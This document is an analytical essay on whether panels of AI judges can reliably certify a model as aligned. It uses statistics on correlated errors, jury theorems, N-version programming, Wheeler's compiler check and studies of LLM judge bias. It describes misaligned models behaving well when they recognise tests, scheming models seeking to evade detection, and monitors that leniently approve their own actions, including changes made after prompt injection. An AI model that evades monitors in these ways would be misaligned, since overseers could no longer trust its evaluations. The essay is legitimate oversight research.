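For larger panels, statisticians use a formula that Leslie Kish developed for surveys. The effective number of judges is how many fully independent judges would carry as much information as a given panel:

effective number = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

The panel has k judges, and ρ is now the average correlation between the errors of each pair. Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent ones when ρ = 0, 2.9 when ρ = 0.26, and 2.3 when ρ = 0.36. As k grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.36 even a thousand judges are equivalent to fewer than 2.8 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine leading models and found that they had two effective votes.

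A large panel of judges can give consistent scores even when the judges share biases. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) separates a judge's lasting biases from the random variation between one judgment and the next. If twelve judges have biases correlated at 0.9, averaging their scores reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, but it shrinks the random variation to 29% of one judge's. A developer who repeats the assessment will therefore get nearly the same score, which is little evidence that the score is right.

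The effective number describes how much error remains in an average. A release decision often depends instead on the chance that every judge misses the same dangerous model, and correlations between pairs of judges do not determine that chance. For example, if three judges each err on half of all cases, and any two err together on a quarter, as independent judges would, all three might never err at once, or they might do so in a quarter of cases.

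### Three passes before a release

The difference matters most when a developer treats several passes as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the prior chance that a new model is misaligned is 10%, and the developer has three AI judges evaluate it. Each judge passes 10% of misaligned models and 95% of aligned ones, and all three pass this model.

If the judges err independently, a misaligned model passes all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. An aligned model passes all three with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. If 10% of models are misaligned to begin with, a model that passes all three judges has about a 0.013% chance of being misaligned, or one in 7,700.

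Now suppose that one common cause makes all three judges miss the same 5% of misaligned models, perhaps because they all learned from the same text to see a certain kind of manipulation as ordinary politeness. Each judge still misses 10% of misaligned models overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the other 95%. A misaligned model now passes all three judges about 5% of the time, nearly always because of the common cause. The remaining risk is about 0.65%, roughly fifty times higher than before.

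| Judges who all pass the model | Remaining risk if errors are independent | Remaining risk with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.12% | 0.64% |
| 3 | 0.013% | 0.65% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 0.92% |

With the common cause, the second judge roughly halves the risk and the third adds nothing. A unanimous pass from ten judges is slightly weaker evidence of alignment than one from two. Each extra judge wrongly fails some aligned models but never fails a misaligned model that the common cause hides, so these misaligned models make up a growing share of those that pass.

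Even if the common cause defeats the judges in only 1% of misaligned cases, the remaining risk after three passes is about 0.14%, eleven times what it would be if the judges were independent. A developer who relied on the effective number of judges would also underestimate the risk. In the 5% example, the correlation between any two judges' misses is 0.47, so the panel is worth about 1.5 independent judges. Calculating with 1.5 judges gives a risk of about 0.35%, roughly half the true figure.

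A developer who tested the judges one at a time would measure the same 10% miss rate whether or not the common cause existed. To detect the common cause, the developer has to give all the judges the same cases with known answers and count how often they fail together. This supports premise 4, that a pass is weakest as evidence when the judged model is misaligned, but only to the extent that common causes exist. Even with the common cause, the three passes reduced the risk from 10% to 0.65%.

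### Jurors who see the same evidence

The hope that many fallible judges can together be reliable goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. His jury theorem concerns a group voting on a question with a right answer. If the members vote independently and each is right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. When each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

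In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) point out that real jurors rarely meet the independence condition. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Every juror sees the hair and may reasonably conclude that the person was there. Adding jurors won't help, because the new ones will see the same hair.

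They express this as a difference in what causes the votes. In Condorcet's model, the truth influences each vote separately, as if each juror had found a fresh clue. In their own model, the truth influences a shared body of evidence, and the evidence influences the votes. Suppose an observer knows a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. The observer can infer that the evidence is probably misleading, and should expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well. On Condorcet's assumptions, the first ten votes would not help the observer predict the eleventh.

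Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would, and that jurors interpret it independently. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer. But even the ideal observer is wrong when the evidence is misleading, so the chance of a correct verdict approaches but never exceeds the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If a court requires 95% confidence to convict, a unanimous vote by ten million jurors may not be enough.

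For AI judges, the body of evidence is usually a set of transcripts. Suppose these look clean for every aligned model and also for 5% of misaligned ones, perhaps because those models recognise the tests and behave well. With the same 10% prior chance of misalignment, even an unlimited number of perfect readers could not reduce the chance that a model with clean transcripts is misaligned below about 0.55%. Dividing the transcripts among the judges doesn't remove the problem. In a 2002 draft of their paper, Dietrich and List note that their model also covers jurors who each see only part of the shared evidence.

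This limit applies equally to human readers and to judges of any lineage, so it is a stronger argument against relying on one kind of evidence than against AI judges in particular. A developer could overcome it by collecting new kinds of evidence, such as readings of the model's internal activity or logs from real use. AI judges with similar training may also misinterpret the evidence in the same way. That would violate the assumption that judges interpret evidence independently, so a panel of them might not even approach the ideal observer's verdict.

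### Why agreement cannot expose a shared error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a developer cannot detect judges' shared errors from their scores alone, for instance by treating disagreement as a warning and agreement as a good sign.

Their proof treats each score as the sum of the true quality of the thing being judged, the judge's general leniency or harshness on that question, and an error that depends on the particular answer. If five judges all give a model about 9 out of 10 for honesty, the model may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 6 and all five overrate it by 3 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so no statistic calculated from them, including the amount of disagreement, can distinguish the two.

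Disagreement among judges reveals errors specific to individual judges, but not the error they all share. Averaging the judgments reduces only the individual errors. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding the shared error requires either an external measure of quality or extra assumptions about how the judges err. This external measure is the "outside check" in the moderate claim against AI judges.

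The check can also mislead developers if it is another AI model. When a developer uses one stronger model as the standard of truth and measures how far the panel departs from it, random errors in the stronger model look exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. If the stronger model makes the same mistakes as the panel, the developer won't see them. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two standards whose errors are unrelated, and they think this is most credible when the standards work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate AI judge.

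Shared errors also do more damage when a developer uses the judges' scores to choose among models. A laboratory that trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the best alignment score may pick one that the judges overrate. Under certain assumptions about how the errors vary, Afrin and Shihab show that, apart from any general leniency, the expected overrating of the winner is at most proportional to √(log K), where K is the number of versions. Going from 10 versions to 1,000 raises this limit by about 73%. Adding judges lowers the limit, but not below the level set by their shared error.

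Panels did help in their experiments. They compared panels of five judges with single judges on school mathematics problems that had an answer key. Each panel or single judge chose the best of 32 attempted answers. The panels picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often and overrated their choices less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly picked better answers than a simple average. The model that produced the answers solved only about 3% of the problems, so the exact sizes of these effects may not carry over to other tasks.

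A developer can detect some shared errors without an answer key by asking the right pair of questions. Gorbett and colleagues give judges two statements of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A judge that accepts both statements must have made a mistake, and if two judges accept both, they must have made the same mistake. This check relies on logic as well as on the scores, which is one of the extra assumptions that Afrin and Shihab's result allows for.

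The method gives only a minimum. Suppose two judges work through 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of the ten, they also accept the true one, so the contradiction reveals the error. In the other four, they accept the false statement and reject the true one, which looks just like a correct answer. A judge trained to be consistent will make mostly errors that involve no contradiction. For example, a judge that has learned to treat manipulation as politeness could call a manipulative model aligned and deny that it is misaligned, without ever contradicting itself.

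### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers faced the same question when they began putting computers in charge of aircraft and nuclear plants. One proposal, from the late 1970s, was N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently and each fails once in a thousand cases, two particular versions should fail together only once in a million. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), interest in the idea has recently revived because language models have made it cheap to write many versions.

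John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports that two earlier studies had treated an output as correct whenever two versions of a program agreed. Those studies could not have found an error that both versions shared, just as a panel of AI judges cannot find a shared error by checking whether its members agree.

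Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests. This produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine.

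The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million cases, at least two programs failed together. Given each program's failure rate, independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

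Programs from different universities shared faults too, so common teaching was not the whole explanation. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered the case where the angle they form is zero but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

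About half of the faults the researchers found occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson offer two possible reasons. Some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places, or testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. The second possibility resembles Bowkis and colleagues' worry that the mistakes AI agents still make after training are mostly ones that reviewers miss.

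Knight and Leveson's result came from one small program, and they said they did not know whether it would extend to others. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it never works. Some of its supporters attacked the experiment anyway. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing the critics of misdescribing their work.

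### Hard cases, and methods that differ on purpose

Programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how with a mathematical model. The model defines the intensity of an input as the share of all programmers who would write a program that fails on it, which measures how hard the input is.

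Suppose programs fail on 1% of inputs on average. If every input is equally hard, two randomly chosen programs both fail on 0.01% of inputs, as independence predicts. Now suppose that 90% of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, while 10% of programs fail on each of the rest. The average failure rate is still 1%, but two randomly chosen programs now both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, which is 0.1% of all inputs and ten times the rate independence predicts.

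In general, the extra overlap equals the variance of the intensity across inputs. Variance is never negative, so in this model two programs can never fail together less often than independent programs would, and they match that rate only if every input is equally hard. Voting can even increase errors on the hardest inputs. If 60% of programmers get an input wrong, a majority of three will get it wrong about 65% of the time.

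Eckhardt and Lee also doubt that a single correlation figure can describe shared failures, because the chance of failing together changes from input to input. Two AI judges could similarly have a low average correlation but both nearly always miss the same small group of cases. Some misaligned models are surely harder to detect than others, and a scheming model would try to be hard to detect. Even judges with nothing in common in their training would therefore tend to miss the same models. Shared lineage can increase this overlap, but removing it would not make the judges fully independent.

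The model assumes that all the programmers come from one population and choose their methods in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend it to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input that is hard with one method may be easy with another, so the extra overlap depends on whether the same inputs are hard with both methods, and it can be negative.

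For example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of input. Programs written with method A fail on 2% of the first kind and never on the second, and programs written with method B do the reverse. Each program fails 1% of the time overall. Two independent programs with that failure rate would both fail on 0.01% of inputs, but a program written with A and one written with B never fail on the same input.

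This is the best theoretical argument against premise 6. It suggests looking for judges that find different cases hard, and that difference may have little to do with who built them. A judge that reads transcripts could miss a model that behaves well only in tests, while a method that examines the model's internal activity might detect it. Two judges from rival developers that read the same transcripts with similar instructions may offer less of an advantage. Littlewood and Miller show that such an advantage is possible, but not that any particular pair of methods has it. For systems in which two out of three versions must agree, they found no simple rule for choosing the best mix without relying on conditions that nobody can verify in practice.

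### What engineers did with the result

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used separately developed software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Keeping the teams apart would have limited communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies did use more than one type of processor.

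The review found no reports of software design faults causing a catastrophic failure in the safety-critical systems that used diverse software. It treats this as weak evidence, because nobody knows how the same systems would have performed with a single, more thoroughly tested version, but it concludes that it is reasonable to believe diversity helped. Boeing's reasoning has a parallel for AI judges, because a developer that keeps a judge independent by not telling it how the judged model works may also make it worse at spotting problems.

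Engineers can measure how often checkers fail together instead of assuming independence, but this takes a lot of testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that engineers need about 4,600 realistic trials without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

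By the same arithmetic, large common causes of failure are easier to detect. If one cause defeats a whole panel in 5% of misaligned cases, testing the panel on 90 such cases would have a 99% chance of revealing at least one joint miss. However, the cases have to resemble the misaligned models that developers might build, and 90 flaws that researchers planted with the same technique may amount to far fewer than 90 independent tests.

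### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's check

A checker of different lineage does work against the compiler attack from the earlier comparison with security review. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the attack in a 1984 lecture, ten years after Paul Karger and Roger Schell had published the basic idea. Thompson's altered compiler put a back door in the login program that let him log in with full control and no password. According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006), the victims noticed nothing even when they took the compiled programs apart, because the compiler had also corrupted the tool they used to do it.

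Many people thought there was no defence, because the compiler's source code looks clean and recompiling it with the same compiler restores the alteration. This is the kind of circularity that premise 2 describes, in which the tool under suspicion helps produce the evidence about itself.

David A. Wheeler found a way out, which he proved formally in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). In its simplest form the check has three steps:

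1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler whose machine code looks different from the suspect's but which should do the same job.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect is unaltered, it and the new compiler are two versions of the same program, so they should translate the same source code into identical output, and the result of step 2 should match the suspect exactly. If the suspect contains Thompson's alteration, the result will differ from it, because the second compiler would not have added the alteration. Wheeler's defence slides (2009) list demonstrations on three compilers, including the widely used GCC.

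The second compiler may have bugs, or even its own back door, as long as it doesn't corrupt this particular compiler in the same way. This usefully corrects premise 2. By analogy, a second AI judge could have faults and still expose a misaligned model, provided it doesn't also excuse that model's kind of misbehaviour.

The check also requires the suspect's source code, a compiler whose output is always the same for the same input, and an uncompromised computer to run the comparison. When Wheeler announced the dissertation, the security researcher Gadi Evron objected that the chain of trust continues past the compiler until people eventually take something on faith. In the exchange, which Evron posted to a security mailing list as *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), Wheeler replied that the word "compiler" can cover other components, so the same method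 can check them. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so people still have to read the source to find out whether it contains anything malicious.

AI developers lack most of these advantages. A language model has no readable source code that states its goals, so a second judge has nothing to rebuild and compare. Two honest judges can also give different verdicts on the same transcript, so a disagreement does not prove that either is corrupt. An attacker would have to plant the same alteration in two unrelated compilers to defeat Wheeler's check, but two language models can pick up the same fault from training on the same web pages, without anyone planning it.

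## Experiments on whether language models make the same mistakes

If premise 3 is right about blind spots, language models should make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. Counting how often they agree is not enough to test this, because two accurate models will agree most of the time by both being right.

### Similarity beyond accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

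similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If their errors are independent, they will both be right on 64% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they agree on 80%, their similarity is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could be, 0.147 / 0.347, or about 0.42. A similarity of zero means two models agree only as often as independent models with the same accuracy. An older measure counted any two wrong answers as agreement, but this one counts wrong answers as agreement only if they are identical. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.

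Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the other answers right or wrong without an answer key. On average, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the share of its answers that the judge marked correct was 0.84. Much of this correlation arises because accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the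 multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

These results could arise without favouritism. A judge without an answer key relies on what it has learned, so if it has learned something false, it will accept the same false claim from any other model. But the experiment does not prove that similarity causes the higher marks. To test that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

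They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of models from other developers in its group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Each model chose the better answer 91–93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Five small models that anyone can download had an average accuracy of 66% and an error correlation of 0.20.

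A higher correlation does not necessarily mean more joint failures. With these averages, two stronger judges would both be wrong on about 5% of pairs, and two weaker judges on about 16%. The trend that Goel and colleagues found is therefore a concern mainly for developers who treat agreement between strong judges as independent confirmation. It is not a reason to prefer weak judges when the strong ones are much more accurate on the task.

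### Panels compared with people

Kohli tested nine models from seven families as judges on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel of nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

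All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If they had erred independently, this would have happened less than once. They gave a unanimous verdict on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. For independent judges with the same accuracy, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best single member on 71.8%. On two other sets of language questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A developer can't just use the best judge, because finding out which one is best requires an answer key. Kohli used the key to give the more accurate judges more weight in the vote, but this barely improved the panel's accuracy.

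To check whether the shared errors came from the questions rather than the judges, Kohli simulated independent judges that had the same error rates as the real ones and did worse on pairs that people disagreed about. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, so this kind of difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall from full independence. Dividing the pairs into ten levels of difficulty instead of three raised this to 13.5%. The simulation would not detect any pairs that are easy for people but hard for every language model. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.46.

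Kohli also estimates that a panel of people would have an effective number of about 4.0 to 5.8, roughly twice that of the AI panels. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels at random for each pair of sentences, in proportion to the answers that the hundred people had given. If 60 of them chose a label, each simulated person had a 60% chance of choosing it. The correlation between simulated people was only about 0.08 to 0.16.

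This method favours people in one respect, because it defines the most common human answer as correct. Most of the crowd can therefore never share a wrong answer, whereas the models can all give the same wrong answer. The simulation also mixes the labellers anew for every pair, so it leaves out any lasting habits that a group of ten people might share. The comparison is evidence that AI judges overlap more than people do on this task, but the factor of two is a rough estimate.

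Adding more models does not help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, put 32 models on the same kinds of question and again found about two effective votes. They also measured how well the panel reproduced the whole spread of human answers, including the minority ones, and found that it did about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the dataset. Adding similar models indefinitely would raise that range only to about 2.4 to 4.0. The estimate also depends on the measure used, since measuring how varied the models' departures from the human answers were gave 4.2 to 6.5 people.

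Li and colleagues found that choosing the members carefully did help. They started with small panels of the most accurate models and replaced at most two members, which increased the variety of each panel's errors by 25–56% and made it slightly more accurate. The strong models had been making the same mistakes: those removed were among the six most accurate, while their replacements ranked 15th or lower. This is mild evidence against premise 6, although accuracy rose by about one percentage point at most, and choosing the replacements required known answers.

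### Questions that every model gets wrong

If every judge on a panel gives a wrong answer, no voting rule can produce a right one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often this happened with 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs of language models predicted 2.1%. Fitting the statistical model to every pair separately raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

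Pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole panel fails, as the earlier example of three judges showed. Chen attributes the gap to problems that every model gets wrong. Suppose 5% of problems are like this, and each model independently fails on 20% of the rest. Two models will both fail on 8.8% of all problems, while ten or even a thousand will all fail on about 5%. The standard statistical model assumes that difficulty varies smoothly, so it can match the 8.8% for two models, but its prediction falls towards zero as the pool grows. Similarly, in Chen's data the prediction was accurate for two models, but the true rate for the full pool was about 2.5 times as high as predicted.

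The exact figure is uncertain because 17 problems is a small number, and the 95% confidence interval is 3% to 8%. An error in the answer key would also look the same as a problem that every model gets wrong. In a test with 63 programming problems, all 18 models failed on the same five.

Joint failure also depended on how Chen asked the questions. On 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model always got the answer right. When Chen asked the same questions without the options, no model got ten of them right. In a large pool, some model will usually guess the right option. Guessing doesn't offer the same protection for alignment verdicts, even though they have only two options, pass and fail. A judge that notices nothing wrong will pass the model, and so will every other judge that misses the same problem.

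A low correlation can even be misleading. Hossain and colleagues built an artificial test in which a group of judges shared a tendency to favour an answer because of its position, and so were wrong together. As they added more of these shared errors, the panel's apparent effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while its majority verdicts became less reliable. A developer monitoring only the average correlation would have thought the panel was improving.

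### Judgments about safety

Correlations between models' errors on exam questions, mathematics problems and sentence pairs may not hold for alignment verdicts. Those tasks have known answers, whereas an alignment verdict is partly a prediction about situations nobody has observed, and the judged model may be trying to hide the evidence. Errors might overlap more on alignment because judges have fewer settled answers to learn from, or less because a vague standard gives them more room to disagree.

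Hossain and colleagues made the closest measurement, also using PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of human preferences between paired answers collected for safety research. Their main panel had five small models, each given two sets of instructions, which they counted as ten judges.

| Study and panel | Material | Judges | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | Language questions, three datasets | 9 | 2.2–2.5 |
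| Li and colleagues, 32 models | Language questions, three datasets | 32 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small models | RewardBench | 10 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small models | Safety preferences | 10 | 2.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | RewardBench | 3 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | Safety preferences | 3 | 1.4 |

On the safety preferences, the three stronger judges lost most of their advantage in accuracy. They were right 71% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.60. Their majority vote was right on 68% of the pairs, slightly below their average accuracy. At that accuracy and correlation, two of the stronger judges would both be wrong on about 21% of pairs, compared with about 19% for two of the small models. On RewardBench, joint failures had been much rarer among the stronger judges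 than among the small models.

This is the best evidence so far for premise 3 on a task close to judging alignment, but the task still differs from judging whether an AI system is aligned. The judges compared two short answers and did not have to read thousands of pages of transcripts or work out what a model might do with more power. Human preferences about safety are also less certain than the answer to a mathematics problem, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements with the people who labelled the data.

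Other safety studies report a good deal of disagreement between judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gave six judges about 350 safety prompts in six languages. The judges often contradicted one another and were worse at spotting problems in areas such as financial advice than at recognising violent content. *ShallowDefend* (2026) likewise found only moderate correlations between judges' verdicts on whether attacks had got past a model's safeguards. Neither result contradicts Hossain and colleagues, because both studies measured agreement between verdicts rather than shared errors, and judges who disagree on many cases can still all miss the same dangerous one.

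Low accuracy may sometimes be a bigger problem than shared mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested AI judges on 6,442 human-verified samples from attempts to make a model produce harmful content. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. Such a judge would add little to a panel even if its errors were independent of the other judges' errors.

Some shared errors may come from the judges' instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automatic judge, on grading work against written criteria. The two kinds made correlated errors. Every judge may have read the criteria too literally, or the human graders may have followed unwritten conventions. The data could not distinguish these explanations from shared training. If unwritten conventions caused the errors, a developer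 would gain more from rewriting its definition of misalignment than from buying a judge with a different lineage.

### Whether judges favour their own work

A judge might also be lenient because it recognises its own writing. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could recognise text it had written. They also found, in tests with news summaries, that models better at recognising their own summaries tended to prefer them more strongly. Many later papers called this self-preference, or even narcissism.

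A good model's answers are often better than the alternatives, so a judge that prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the score a judge gives its own answer with a separate "gold" judgment of that answer's quality, and counts only the difference as bias. But a judge may wrongly prefer its own answer for reasons other than having written it. If it got a question wrong, it probably also has trouble judging answers to that question, and may accept wrong answers from any model.

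Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separate these two explanations in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They first measure how strongly a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is worse than a rival's. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also loses to the rival, and measure again. They count only the difference as self-preference. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% chance of winning on one set of exam questions. Subtracting the result for the replacement answers left about 19 percentage points.

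Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods exceeded the control. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiments, GPT-4 judged other models' inferior summaries more favorably than its own inferior ones, by 18 to 23 percentage points. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior in those reruns, and people had validated its instructions only on a small scale. Larger models generally kept more of their self-preference after the correction.

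Two later studies disagree about how much self-preference remains after accounting for the quality of the work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds no significant self-preference among ten judges. Two judges that gave inflated ratings accounted for much of the original effect. In medicine, by contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, by 0.3 to 2.9 places. The size of this gap did not follow the quality of the answers. The gap could still partly reflect mistakes about medicine, since a model that has learned something false will rank an answer containing it highly, whoever wrote it.

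The correction by Roytburg and colleagues changes the concern about alignment verdicts more than it removes it. A developer could solve self-preference by never letting a model judge itself. But if judges are unreliable on the questions they would get wrong themselves, a different judge helps only if it gets different questions wrong.

Self-preference also appears in ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the same standards as human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. But the models may like the way AI systems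 in general write and design, rather than their own work in particular. Epoch could test this by asking each model to compare the human work with another model's output.

### Rating an action just taken

The clearest evidence that models are lenient towards themselves comes from an experiment that keeps the action the same and changes only where it appears. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions such as changing code or forwarding an email. In one version, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other, it appeared in the model's own earlier turn, or the model produced and rated it in the same response.

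Models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve a code change made after a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in the material the model was reading). A few ratings changed drastically. For example, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was in its own turn. Large shifts in favor of the model's own action were five to ten times as common as shifts in the opposite direction.

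The bias also made the ratings less useful for telling good work from bad. In a new conversation, a working code change had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a broken one. The chance fell to 89% when models rated their code in the same response in which they wrote it. Scores rose most for broken code, which is what a monitor needs to catch. Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently help.

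Telling a model that it had written something made little difference. The effect was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself, and much weaker when researchers placed another model's or a person's action in the model's turn. The problem is easy to miss because developers often test a monitor on a fixed collection of examples from elsewhere, where a model that judges its own actions leniently can look reliable.

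A developer can avoid much of this bias by having a fresh copy of the model judge each action in a new conversation. Most formal alignment assessments already work roughly this way, with a separate judge reading a finished transcript, so the result matters more for coding agents that approve their own changes. The fresh copy still has the same training as the model that acted, so it will miss whatever that training did not teach them to notice.

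## Experiments with judges from a different developer or model family

A developer that distrusts its own model as a judge can use a competitor's model instead. Premise 6 is that this won't help enough, because no available AI judge differs enough from the judged model. Testing this requires measuring how much of the overlap between two models' mistakes comes from a shared developer or model family, and how much remains between models with no known connection.

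### Wrong answers that cross company lines

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Stanford's Helm with 71 models and a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. The average was 60% on Helm, where each question has three wrong options and models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

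Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two strangers would probably also choose the same wrong answer on more than a third of the questions they both missed. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions they both missed. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about 8. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points to a starting level of 60%.

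Accuracy had a much larger effect on Helm, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same improvement added only 5 points, less than a shared company did, but the effect grows quickly as both models become more accurate. Extending the formula to two models two standard deviations above average gives an increase of about 15 points, roughly as much as a shared company and architecture together. Developers will usually choose a judge from among the most accurate models, so considerable overlap would remain even if they avoided their own models.

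Models from different companies can also have a connection that isn't public. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A laboratory that used one to check the other would believe its judge was independent, but the judge would have had almost no independence on this test.

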